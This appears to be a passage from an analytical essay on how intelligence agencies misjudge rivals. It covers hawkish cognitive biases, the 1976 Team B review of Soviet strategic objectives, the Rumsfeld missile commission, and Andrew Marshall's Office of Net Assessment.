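Iraq is a clearer example. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz, quoted by Defense Media Network, says analysts thought no rational leader would accept the political damage of deception unless he had something to hide. They did not consider that Saddam Hussein wanted to escape sanctions but also to look strong at home and abroad. He therefore destroyed his stocks but kept hindering inspectors and leaving doubt about what remained.

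Team B also made the mistake of reasoning from American plans when it argued that the Soviet Backfire bomber could have an intercontinental role. The panel pointed out that the United States planned to use its own FB-111, which had a shorter unrefuelled range, against Soviet targets by refuelling it. This comparison showed what the Backfire could do but not how Soviet commanders planned to use it. The panel acknowledged that the aircraft's bases, training flights and lack of tankers suggested targets in Europe and China.

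Analysts may also attribute only part of their own side's thinking to a rival, as they did in the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. Attributing more of it would have produced better forecasts. An analyst who rejects the comparison with his own country still needs evidence of how the rival differs.

### Kahneman and Renshon's hawkish biases

Experimental psychology offers more general reasons why people might misjudge a rival. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) list seven biases that they think make a hawk's advice more persuasive than it should be. The table pairs each bias with an experiment they cite and the effect they expect in a conflict.

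| Bias | Experiment | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | In a war game, players who attacked unprovoked were especially likely to have overrated themselves | Both sides expect to win |
| Fundamental attribution error | Readers took essays about Fidel Castro to show the writers' real views, even when told that the writers had been assigned a side | Leaders blame a rival's character for acts that its situation explains |
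| Illusion of transparency | People overestimated how obvious their lies were to others | Leaders think a rival can see that they mean no harm |
| Loss aversion | People who had been given a mug valued it at $7.12, and people without one at $3.50 | Concessions seem larger than what the other side gives in return |
| Risk seeking in losses | Most people preferred a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900 | The losing side fights on |
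| Pseudo-certainty | 74% chose a "sure" $30 in a second round that they had a 25% chance of reaching, but only 42% chose a plain 25% chance of $30 | Leaders plan as if war were certain |
| Reactive devaluation | Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when told that it was Palestinian | Leaders undervalue a rival's offers |

Not all hawkish biases enlarge a threat. Positive illusions make it seem smaller, since a leader who overrates his own army is likely to underrate the enemy's by comparison. Loss aversion, risk seeking and reactive devaluation are more relevant to bargaining than to estimates.

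The fundamental attribution error has a more direct effect on how people judge a threat. In interviews, political activists in five Middle Eastern countries attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to circumstances. A rival can do nothing to improve its reputation with someone who reasons this way. Learning about the error does not correct it, and longer thought may make matters worse. In one computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the others' motives became more suspicious of them. This is troubling for intelligence analysts, who spend their careers thinking about what rivals intend.

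Pseudo-certainty, in this case reasoning as if war were certain, is a possible source of worst-case planning. Kahneman and Renshon use the example of Israeli hawks who opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt because it would be valuable in a war. The risk of defeat is the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing it. If keeping the territory meant a 50% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing that war, the risk of defeat would be 5%. If returning it meant a 10% chance of war and a 30% chance of losing, the risk would be 3%. A planner who considered only what would happen once war began would keep the territory, even though the overall risk of defeat was higher.

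Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that most of the experiments behind the biases did not involve conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They also accept that suspicion is sometimes correct. They noticed the hawkish pattern by chance while listing biases and found "no deep reason" for it. Some of the biases vary between people. One study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese than among Canadians, and experienced traders show little loss aversion over goods they trade.

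Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups, which make most government decisions, are less biased than individuals. Their three large experiments covered reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses and a tendency to see actions as intentional. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Discussion alone evidently does not remove these biases, but the participants, unlike national estimators, did not have weeks to examine secret evidence or rival agencies checking their drafts.

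### Whether power makes its holders feel threatened

These biases do not readily explain why powerful countries sometimes fear much weaker ones. Experiments with an imaginary nuclear threat suggest that power itself may be a cause. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually attacking with its nuclear weapons. Some also read that their own country was much stronger and had a 90% chance of stopping the programme by force, while others read that the two countries were about equal and force had a 10% chance of working. People leading the stronger country saw the neighbour as slightly more threatening, although the stated danger was the same. An experiment with 1,434 Americans in May 2024 had a similar result.

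The experiments do not isolate the proposed explanation, gut feeling, very well, because the leaders of stronger countries also had much better odds of a successful attack. In the American experiment, one of the three measures of intuitive thinking was agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Someone with a 90% chance of success could agree with that after careful thought. Power also increased support for an attack much more than it increased the perceived threat, so some participants may have favoured attacking and then rated the danger to match.

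Evidence from outside the laboratory also links a sense of strength to seeing more threats, but it cannot establish that one causes the other. Among 245 members of the Russian elite interviewed in 2020, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In some 142 million words of American foreign-policy documents from the Cold War, words for threat were more closely associated with words for American strength than with words for American weakness. But an official comparing the two sides' forces would mention both American strength and Soviet threats, whether or not feeling strong had made him more fearful.

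Analysts who believe their own side is weak can also overestimate a threat. Garthoff attributes the dire judgments of Soviet intentions in the late 1940s and early 1950s to a belief that the West was militarily weak. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, although the country had no stockpile ready for use. The memorandum suggested that Soviet leaders might feel justified in taking a substantial risk of war that year.

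## Competitive analysis and the Team B review of 1976

Analysts who share a mistaken assumption are unlikely to notice it by checking one another's work. One remedy is competitive analysis, in which a second group examines the same evidence to see whether it supports a different conclusion. If two competent groups read the same photographs and intercepts differently, they must be reasoning from different assumptions, and each has to state and defend its own. Officials then learn how much an estimate depends on evidence and how much on judgment. If the groups agree, officials can trust the estimate more, provided the second group was free to disagree.

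The best-known trial of competitive analysis is the American Team B exercise of 1976. Its organisers wanted to correct a tendency to underestimate the Soviet Union, but the official forecasts had already begun to overestimate it.

### The advisory board's complaint

On 8 August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board complained to President Ford about the previous year's estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. In it, the intelligence agencies had judged it extremely unlikely that Soviet leaders would conclude within ten years that they could attack the United States and prevent devastating retaliation. The board's chairman, George W. Anderson Jr., called the estimate "seriously misleading" and complacent (*Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, 1975). He thought the agencies were too confident that American submarines would stay hidden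 and that American bombers could fly in under Soviet radar.

His third objection concerned the accuracy of new Soviet missiles, on which experts disagreed. Anderson complained that the estimators had averaged the best and worst cases when the data could support either. This was a reasonable criticism, because if a missile will miss by either 200 metres or 600, depending on which theory of its guidance is right, an average of 400 describes neither case. The difference mattered because halving the miss distance raises the chance of destroying a buried silo about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

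Anderson asked for competing analyses of the most important questions. He also suggested that the agencies make their best case that the country faced a serious problem, and their best case that it did not.

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted, and the agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him. In *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, his reply to Ford, Colby (1975) doubted that an improvised group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies. Such a group could describe various weapons the Soviet Union might develop, but he thought intelligence officers also had a duty to say which dangers were unlikely. He added that the agencies' chiefs had just spent a whole day hearing opposing arguments on seven critical questions, including missile accuracy, and asked the board to read the resulting estimate first.

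The board found weaknesses in that estimate too and repeated its proposal in April 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). George Bush, the future president, had succeeded Colby by then. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that an aide asked Bush on 26 May to approve the ground rules, and that he wrote back "Let her fly!! OK".

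### How the objectives panel worked

The exercise had three outside panels. Two dealt with technical questions: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the ability of Soviet air defences to stop low-flying bombers. The third, Team B, examined what Soviet leaders wanted from their nuclear forces. It also took up submarine detection because that subject had no panel of its own.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran official, and Paul Wolfowitz, a younger one. Team B wrote in the introduction to its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more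 ambitious than the estimates suggested, and no outside panel was asked to look for a good case that they were less ambitious.

The panel's minutes, in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), record that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as a belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The panel's library of documents was not due to be ready for another five days. This suggests that the panel began with a conclusion and set out to build the case for it, but it doesn't prove that the members had ignored the evidence, because Graham and others already knew the estimates from their earlier jobs.

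Team B had twelve weeks, and some members could spare only a day or two a week. The panel admitted in its report that this was too little time. Team A consisted of the usual drafters of the national estimate. After the first drafts, the two teams met to criticise each other's work, revised their own drafts and then argued before the agencies' chiefs, according to the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977).

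### Team B's argument

Team B's central claim was that the agencies had misread Soviet motives and had therefore consistently underestimated Soviet programmes. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Satellites and listening posts gave the agencies plenty of evidence about Soviet weapons but little about what they were for.
2. Analysts neglected the evidence about purposes, such as Soviet military writings, leaders' speeches to the Communist Party and Russian history.
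3. Nobody can interpret a weapons programme without some idea of its purpose, so analysts fell back on American ideas without noticing. This was mirror-imaging.
4. Americans saw nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent and military spending as a burden. Estimators therefore expected Soviet leaders to slow down once they had a reliable deterrent.
5. Soviet doctrine treated nuclear weapons as one instrument of policy among many, and Soviet leaders would keep building until they could fight and win a nuclear war.

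The panel also accused the agencies of judging each Soviet programme in isolation. Better air defences, deeper shelters and more accurate missiles might each look unimportant, but together they could let a country strike first, shoot down some of the retaliating bombers and protect many of its people from the rest of the counterattack.

Considering programmes together was good advice, but Team B applied it in a way that could only make the threat look larger. Programmes considered together also have to fit within one budget, and Team B had ruled out that test by insisting that civilian needs placed no limit on Soviet nuclear forces. The agencies' own forecasts failed the same test in the 1980s.

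The panel said it had not attempted "anything like a net assessment", meaning a comparison of how the two sides' strengths and weaknesses would interact. It examined what Soviet leaders were striving for "without trying to assess their chances of success". Yet it warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Whether they could achieve this depended largely on American forces, which the panel mostly left out of its analysis. By Garthoff's count, the United States still had 9,200 long-range warheads in 1980, against 6,000 for the Soviet Union.

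Staff working for the Director of Central Intelligence checked the panel's criticisms against the estimates made since 1960. Their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), is useful because they accepted much of the criticism of their own colleagues. They agreed that mirror-imaging had contributed to the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. Soviet military thinkers had considered a policy of assured destruction under Khrushchev, which would have required only enough weapons to devastate an attacker, but they had dropped it by the mid-1960s. The reviewers also accepted that analysts rarely considered Soviet programmes together, partly because officials seldom asked them to.

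They rejected the suggestion that the estimators had tailored their judgments to suit American policy. They also concluded that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view of Soviet aims. They thought Team B had identified real faults in the estimates but had not shown that its own view was better supported.

### Its forecasts and what happened

The table compares Team B's judgments with the outcomes that Garthoff reports.

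| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | Programme would "continue apace" | None deployed |
| SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile | Could be converted to intercontinental range | None converted |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | Better than the agencies thought | Worse than Team B thought |
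| Mobile missile defence | Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| Civil defence | On course to hold casualties to an "acceptable level" | Large but ineffective programme |
| Military spending | Build-up free of economic limits | Growth had just slowed, and stayed low for nine years |

All the errors Garthoff listed exaggerated the threat. He chose the examples and was not a neutral judge, since he had helped negotiate the first treaty limiting the two sides' nuclear weapons and Team B was hostile to such talks. The panel had also hedged some of its claims, writing "perhaps 500" bombers and treating the conversion of SS-20s as an option that Moscow would keep. But the number of bombers does not depend on Garthoff's opinions, and the Soviet Union did not deploy the submarine-detection systems or particle-beam weapons that the panel feared.

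The Backfire forecast resembled the bomber gap estimates of the 1950s. In 1976 the Soviet air force had just over 20 Backfires at two operational bases. Team B took the factory's expansion as a sign that production might be even faster than it had forecast, much as Air Force analysts had once estimated Bison production from the plant's floor space.

On civil defence, the panel relied on the kind of evidence it accused others of neglecting. It cited a claim in a 1969 Soviet manual that protective measures could limit losses to 5–8% of the urban population, and added that American military analyses supported the figure. The manual is good evidence that Soviet officials wanted people to prepare for nuclear war, but much weaker evidence that the preparations would work, because its writers presumably wanted to persuade civilians that the effort was worthwhile.

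In May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, although it had not found any more weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told President Ford that month that American analysts had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, which made no difference to the strength of the forces. Team B mistakenly took the new estimate as confirmation that the armed forces had first claim on the economy. But if the same weapons cost twice as much as analysts had believed, additional ones would be harder to afford, so the estimate was at least as good an argument for an economic limit on Soviet forces as against one.

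The agencies' forecasts of Soviet nuclear modernisation in these years were already too high, and Team B's were higher still, so officials who settled on a figure halfway between the two would generally have ended up further from the truth than if they had accepted the agencies' forecasts.

### The two technical panels

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the technical panels much more rewarding. It described real give-and-take between the panels and the agencies' analysts, and called the panels' contribution constructive.

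At a joint meeting in September 1976, Roland Herbst of the missile panel explained that accuracy was hard to judge because it depended on the quality of the guidance instruments, which nobody could work out from a missile's design. According to the CIA minutes, he acknowledged having no data on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19. His group nevertheless believed that Soviet instruments were better than the agencies thought, and noted that Soviet crews, unlike American ones, tested missiles from operational silos.

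The air-defence panel thought American bombers would have great difficulty getting through. One member, Jim Drake, said Soviet defences could probably reduce an attacking force to 10–15% of its original size. He added that Soviet forces practised against low-flying aircraft less than the panel would have expected. His colleague Charles Lerch replied that such exercises were becoming more frequent. Both men complained that they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

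The technical panels worked better with the agencies, but this did not make their conclusions right. The missile panel had reason to suspect that the agencies were again underestimating Soviet missile accuracy, but the official figures soon became too high. Garthoff attributes the later changes in the estimates to new evidence, not to the outside panels' arguments. The much stronger Soviet air defences that the Pentagon expected in those years never appeared.

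### The Senate committee's verdict and the replies

The committee accepted that outside experts could usefully review estimates, but concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" its result. It found that Team B had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. It also faulted the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to argue against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion.

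Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the Team B exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He argued that the advisory board had considered the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. He pointed out that the armed services could already record dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. Hart also objected to basing a national estimate mainly on the worst case, because a president needed to know what was likely as well as what was possible.

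The evidence supports much of Hart's account of Team B, whose members and mandate both favoured a higher estimate. It is less clear that the advisory board intended this from the start. Anderson had proposed making the best case for both sides, which he probably would not have done if he had wanted only a bleaker conclusion.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, and Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, defended the panel, arguing that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet build-up for a decade or more. Wallop said the agencies first predicted that Moscow would not match the number of American missiles, then that it would not exceed the number by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. Moynihan thought it sensible to ask the estimators' critics to explain why such errors kept happening. Pipes and his colleagues similarly wrote in their report that they had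 studied old estimates to find "persistent flaws", not to assign blame.

The forecasts of the 1960s were indeed too low, but Moynihan's own example suggests an answer to this defence. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Those analysts had been right, but they would probably have argued for low forecasts just as the official forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles were about to become far too low. Critics who were right about the last error may push an estimate the wrong way if the agencies have already corrected for it.

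Wallop also objected that the committee had refused to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. He doubted that anyone could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate. The objection was strong, and Moynihan likewise wanted to judge estimates by how well they predicted events. In 1978 it was too early to test Team B's forecasts this way, but they have since failed that test.

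### Influence and later reputation

On 26 December 1976, three weeks before Ford left office, The New York Times reported the panel's gloomy conclusions. The Senate committee said a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees" was incorrect. It could not establish who was behind the leaks. Garthoff judges that the panel made some CIA statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged Air Force intelligence officers who already shared its views, but had little direct effect on the estimates.

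The political effect of the Team B review is hard to measure. *Team B*, a 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the outside experts contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the panel's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. But Soviet forces were also growing in those years, so officials might have become more worried even without the review.

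The panel still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy published *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a set of excerpts with a short introduction. The institute credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging and the other faults the panel identified still distort American assessments of rivals. The CIA's own review partly supports this, since it upheld several of the panel's criticisms of method. But the institute does not compare the panel's forecasts with later events. Its excerpts also omit two important reasons for caution: the sentence about choosing members with a "more somber view" and the statement that the panel had attempted no net assessment. The cuts are marked, and a footnote gives the location of the full report.

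### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress sponsored a similar exercise in the 1990s. In 1995 the intelligence agencies forecast that for the next fifteen years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the contiguous United States. Supporters of missile defence thought this complacent. A review led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, largely backed the agencies, but Congress also created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Ford's defence secretary.

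The nine commissioners held more varied views than the members of Team B. They included both Wolfowitz and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised missile defence. In July 1998 they unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. They added that Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years.

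The five-year figure came largely from engineers at American defence firms, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The commission asked them how long they would need to build an intercontinental missile starting from the position of a country such as Iran. This was another kind of mirror-imaging, because experienced American engineers might avoid mistakes that would delay a newcomer for years. The firms also worked on missile defence and stood to gain from a short estimate.

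Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which seemed to confirm the warning. But North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, nineteen years after the report, and Iran had not tested one by the end of 2024. The agencies' fifteen-year forecast was still correct when it expired in 2010. The commission's claim is not strictly false, because the five years were to begin with a decision that outsiders might never be able to date. For the same reason, officials could not use the claim to judge how likely an attack was in any particular year.

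### What makes a second team useful

Officials learn little when a panel chosen for its opinions reaches the expected verdict. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an estimate is too low, and appoints a panel of known critics. The critics would call the estimate too low 95% of the time if it was too low, and 85% of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, their criticism should raise the official's 30% only to about 32%. The same criticism from a mixed panel that was right 75% of the time in either case should raise it to about 56%. The official would learn much more if the critics unexpectedly endorsed the estimate, which should lower the 30% to about 13%.

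Officials can also examine a panel's reasoning instead of relying on its verdict, and this is the best argument for appointing critics. People who dislike an estimate will search harder for its hidden assumptions, and Team B did find some. But Team B's own arguments needed equally able and motivated opponents. A second set of critics could have looked for signs that the estimates were too high, such as strain in the Soviet economy. Garthoff thinks a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976.

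A panel's instructions can matter as much as its membership. The Rumsfeld Commission had a fairly balanced membership, but its best-known conclusion was about what a rival could do. A panel asked only whether a larger threat is possible will nearly always find that it is. Colby's two duties apply to outsiders as well, so a second team should have to say how likely its alternative is and make predictions that others can check. Team B deserves some credit for making a checkable prediction, though it forecast 500 bombers and the actual number was 235.

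Debate over technical questions is more productive, since a new measurement can change someone's mind. But organisers cannot avoid broader questions, because mistaken assumptions about Soviet aims caused some of the worst errors in the estimates. Evidence about aims can usually be read in several ways, so a panel's prior opinions have more influence on its answer. Balanced membership therefore matters most for the kind of question Team B received.

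One of Team B's best proposals was that every major estimate include a review of forecasts from the previous two to ten years, written by analysts who had not made those forecasts. Such a review can reveal uncorrected bad assumptions. But it is a poor guide to whether the next forecast should be higher or lower, because errors take years to become visible. Team B's own history of the estimates covered 1962 to 1975, when the best-known errors were underestimates, and in 1976 nobody could yet see that the newest forecasts were too high.

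The panel also wanted new teams of outsiders to report directly to the president, perhaps every two years, with no agency allowed to revise their work. This would stop officials from weakening conclusions they disliked. But the agencies could comment only after the report had been delivered, when the president might already have accepted it. Including the agencies' reply in the same document would preserve the outsiders' independence and let the president read both arguments together.

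## Net assessment and the Pentagon office created to do it

Net assessment, which Team B said it had not attempted, compares two sides' strengths and weaknesses as they would interact. An assessor considers the rival's shortages, bad habits and costs as well as its weapons, and follows both sides over decades to see which way the balance is moving. The assessor also asks how each government sees the balance, because a government may attack if it wrongly thinks it is ahead, or rearm if it wrongly thinks it is behind.

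Net assessment depends on ordinary intelligence. An assessor needs to know roughly how many missiles or divisions the rival has, and a mistake in that number carries over into the comparison.

### When a count and a net assessment disagree

Suppose a large country with 40 divisions and a small one with 10 dispute a mountain border. The large country leads four to one in divisions, but neither country's railway reaches the border. Trucks have to carry supplies the last 800 km on the large country's side and the last 200 km on the small country's. Each truck carries 5 tonnes and covers 200 km a day, and each division uses 500 tonnes of supplies a day.

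| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions in the army | 40 | 10 |
| Trucks | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Round trip from railway to border | 8 days | 2 days |
| Trucks reaching the border each day | 500 | 1,000 |
| Supplies reaching the border each day | 2,500 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Divisions it can support there | 5 | 10 |

At the border, the small country has a two-to-one advantage. The two sides could support equal forces, six divisions each, only at a line about 133 km inside the large country.

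But if the large country is extending its railway to within 200 km of the border, it will eventually be able to support 20 divisions there and will gain the advantage, even if neither army grows. It will still lack the three-to-one local advantage that, by a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs. The comparison also changes what the small country should buy, because an eleventh division would be useless at the border when its trucks can supply only ten. More trucks would help, and so would aircraft that could cut the new railway.

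How each side sees the balance also matters. The small country's leaders might see 40 divisions against their 10 and give up territory they could have held, while the same count might lead the large country's leaders to start a war they expect to win easily.

*Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) reports a calculation of this kind that analysts had made for Asia. Andrew Marshall was then at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, and later ran the Pentagon's net assessment office. The analysts drew lines on a map to show how far from home the United States and China could each support a given number of units. The lines for equal forces met well inside the Asian continent, even in difficult country such as India's northern borders. Many people had assumed that China would have the advantage there.

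A net assessment can also be more alarming than a count of forces. Marshall's example is the German attack of 1940, which defeated France in six weeks. The French and British forces were about equal to Germany's in numbers and equipment, so anyone relying on the totals would have expected a stalemate.

### Marshall's objections to counting forces

Marshall argued in the same paper that a country has military power only in relation to another country and in a particular situation. Saying that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960 meant little without knowing how Soviet forces had changed. He was not sure that military power could be ranked. If country A can defeat B and B can defeat C, A may still be unable to defeat C, for instance because A cannot transport its forces that far.

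Most published comparisons avoided these difficulties. The yearbook of the Institute for Strategic Studies in London listed each country's troops, divisions, ships and budget and left readers to judge the balance. Marshall found it useful, but he called such lists "mere tabulations" and thought they led readers to assume that equal forces meant equal power. Adding up the forces of an alliance was worse, because allies train differently and may not want to fight the same war.

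The weakness of more elaborate calculations was that they usually assumed both sides would fight equally well. Marshall thought history showed that this was neither the most likely case nor the most important one. He wanted estimates that allowed for ordinary human error, "misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". An analyst who ignores such failings in a rival will tend to overestimate the rival.

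Marshall noted that military staffs included safety margins in their estimates of how a campaign might go because they used these estimates to work out what their own side needed. The estimates were therefore a poor measure of the rival's strength.

Marshall also described a "symmetry syndrome" in military planning. When an opponent bought bombers, a country tended to buy more bombers too, although better air defences might have been more sensible. He thought planners liked symmetry because it spared them uncertain calculations about how a war would go. It also let officers concentrate on their main peacetime problem of keeping their organisation healthy on a small budget.

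Matching a rival weapon for weapon makes overestimates more expensive, because a service will request another bomber of its own for each one it wrongly adds to the rival's total. A planner who asks what the extra bombers could do may decide that they call for fighters instead, or for no response.

The same preference for symmetry affected arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates said no attack could come without a visible movement of ground forces. The two sides spent much of the conference trying to persuade each other. Marshall pointed out that the West could have offered to let Soviet inspectors watch its ground forces if Western inspectors could watch Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this trade, because everyone assumed a fair agreement had to treat both sides alike.

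### Forecasting what a bureaucracy will build

Most of a rival's military budget goes on programmes it has already begun, so Marshall thought its forces were fairly predictable for about four or five years. To predict them further ahead, a forecaster had to understand how the rival's military organisations made decisions, and Marshall did not believe that anyone yet understood this.

Marshall and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed the growth of Soviet forces from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. They concluded that the usual explanations, which generally assumed that Soviet leaders chose weapons to suit a doctrine, were substantially wrong. Soviet military journals had been stagnant under Stalin, even though the country began its atomic bomb and missile programmes and greatly expanded its air defences in those years. After his death the journals were full of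 argument, but the forces changed little. Marshall also warned against reading a Soviet tank marshal's articles as simply his own view of modern war, since the officer was probably defending the tank forces' share of the budget.

Ten years later, Team B criticised the intelligence agencies for neglecting Soviet military writings. If the journals had been a poor guide to what the Soviet Union built in two earlier periods, Team B needed a reason to think they had become reliable.

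In a planning game at RAND, players designed forces for each superpower under limits meant to resemble real ones, such as fixed shares of the budget for different missions. Their forces were still unrealistically efficient. Players scrapped ineffective weapons faster than real governments did, and spent more on new equipment and research and less on wages and maintenance. Analysts who imagine how they would spend a rival's budget are likely to make the same mistake and overestimate the force the rival will get for its money.

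Bureaucracy can also make a rival stronger than expected. An organisation may keep producing weapons long after it has enough for any sensible plan. The 1995 study for Marshall's office concluded that Soviet arms factories had done this. Such overproduction may partly explain why American forecasts in the 1960s were too low.

### The office under Marshall and Baker

The Office of Net Assessment began in 1973. According to CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, it came out of an agreement between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary. The Department of Defense (2026) lists Marshall as the office's director from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015. Under the directive that defined his job, he was to compare American military capabilities and potential with those of other countries and identify "emerging or future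 threats or opportunities".

The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year, much of which paid for outside studies. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) lists studies the institute wrote for Marshall, including one from 2003 on Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine.

Marshall advised the secretary and deputy secretary of defence directly, so he did not need the Air Force's approval to question a claim about enemy bombers. But he had no power to make anyone listen, and his influence varied with the secretary, as a report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) notes. Donald Rumsfeld relied on him heavily in the early 2000s.

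James Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, took over in May 2015. According to *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025), his appointment was meant to turn the office towards nearer threats. Under Marshall it had become known for looking 20 or 30 years ahead, although he had warned in 1966 about forecasts beyond five years. Slow trends such as population and economic growth are easier to project over decades than the number of missiles a government will buy, but Marshall's own argument was still a reason to treat the office's long-range military forecasts with caution.

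### The dispute over the Soviet defence burden

Marshall's longest argument with the CIA was about the share of Soviet output spent on the armed forces, which economists call the defence burden. Until 1976 the CIA put it at 6–8% of gross national product. When the agency doubled its estimate of military spending that year, its estimate of the share rose to 11–13%, and by the late 1980s it was 15–17%. Marshall thought all these estimates were too low, and by the end of the Cold War he believed the full burden might be around 30%.

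The burden is a fraction, so the two sides could disagree about either part of it:

burden = military spending / total output

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending mainly by counting weapons, soldiers and activities and working out what each would cost. Marshall argued that this method missed costs that satellites could not detect or that Moscow paid through civilian budgets, such as spare factory capacity for wartime and aid to allied states. He also thought the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. Many Soviet goods were so poor that their official prices greatly exaggerated their value.

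The two corrections reinforce each other. Suppose an analyst puts total output at 100 and military spending at 15, a burden of 15%. If hidden costs add another 5 and true output is only 75, the burden is 20/75, or about 27%, which is nearly double the first estimate even though the error in each part was moderate.

In 1989 the Soviet government admitted to a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the figure it had been publishing. That was only about 8% of Soviet output by official statistics, and few Western analysts believed it was complete. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev put defence spending at 18% of national income. The Soviet measure of national income left out many services, so his figure implies a smaller share of gross national product, probably not far from the CIA's estimate.

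Marshall was clearly right that the estimates made before 1976 were much too low. It is unclear whether 30% was nearer the truth than 15–17%. Soviet planners set prices by decree, so a factory might pay far less for steel to make tanks than the steel had cost the country. There may never have been accounts, even secret ones, that showed the full cost. The figure also depends on what counts as military spending, since a subsidy to Cuba was partly a military expense and partly a political one.

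A high burden could make the Soviet Union look more dangerous, as it did to Team B, but it also meant that Moscow would find further weapons harder to afford. Marshall therefore favoured American weapons that would cost the Soviet Union more to counter than they cost the United States to build, such as bombers that forced Moscow to defend an enormous border against air attack.

The CIA overestimated how fast Soviet military spending grew after 1976. This does not contradict Marshall's view, because the level of spending could still have been higher than the CIA estimated.

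### Whether the office restrained worst-case estimates

Marshall's approach should have made exaggeration harder because it required analysts to consider the rival's waste, its costs and the forces it would face, all of which a worst-case estimate tends to leave out. His office bought no weapons and had no military service's budget to protect. Its instructions also covered opportunities, so a rival's weakness was worth reporting.

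It is much harder to show that the office had this effect. The national estimates overstated Soviet nuclear modernisation for almost all of the office's first thirteen years, and the auditors of the nuclear triad found the same one-sided error in the Pentagon's own claims. Marshall's staff did not prevent these errors, but they did not write the national estimates or the services' budget requests, and the errors might have been larger without the office.

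Marshall also had ties to people who thought the official estimates were too low, and he briefed Team B in 1976. The briefing complicates the view that he consistently opposed worst-case thinking, though it doesn't make him responsible for Team B's report, which ignored much of what he had written about Soviet bureaucracy. An office whose job is to find emerging threats also has a reason to keep finding them. The contractors who write its studies want further contracts and may sense which conclusions are welcome.

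The political scientist Michael Desch disputes Marshall's reputation in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, his National Interest review of an admiring book by Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts. He calls Marshall's record "far more mixed" than admirers admit and says that Marshall hedged his bets. In 1999, after almost twenty years of studying how new technology, including computers and precise weapons, might transform warfare, Marshall conceded that nobody had an analytic framework for the effects of information warfare, or adequate models of it. Such honesty is a virtue in an estimator, and Desch's complaint about hedging applies better to forecasts so hedged that no outcome could prove them wrong.

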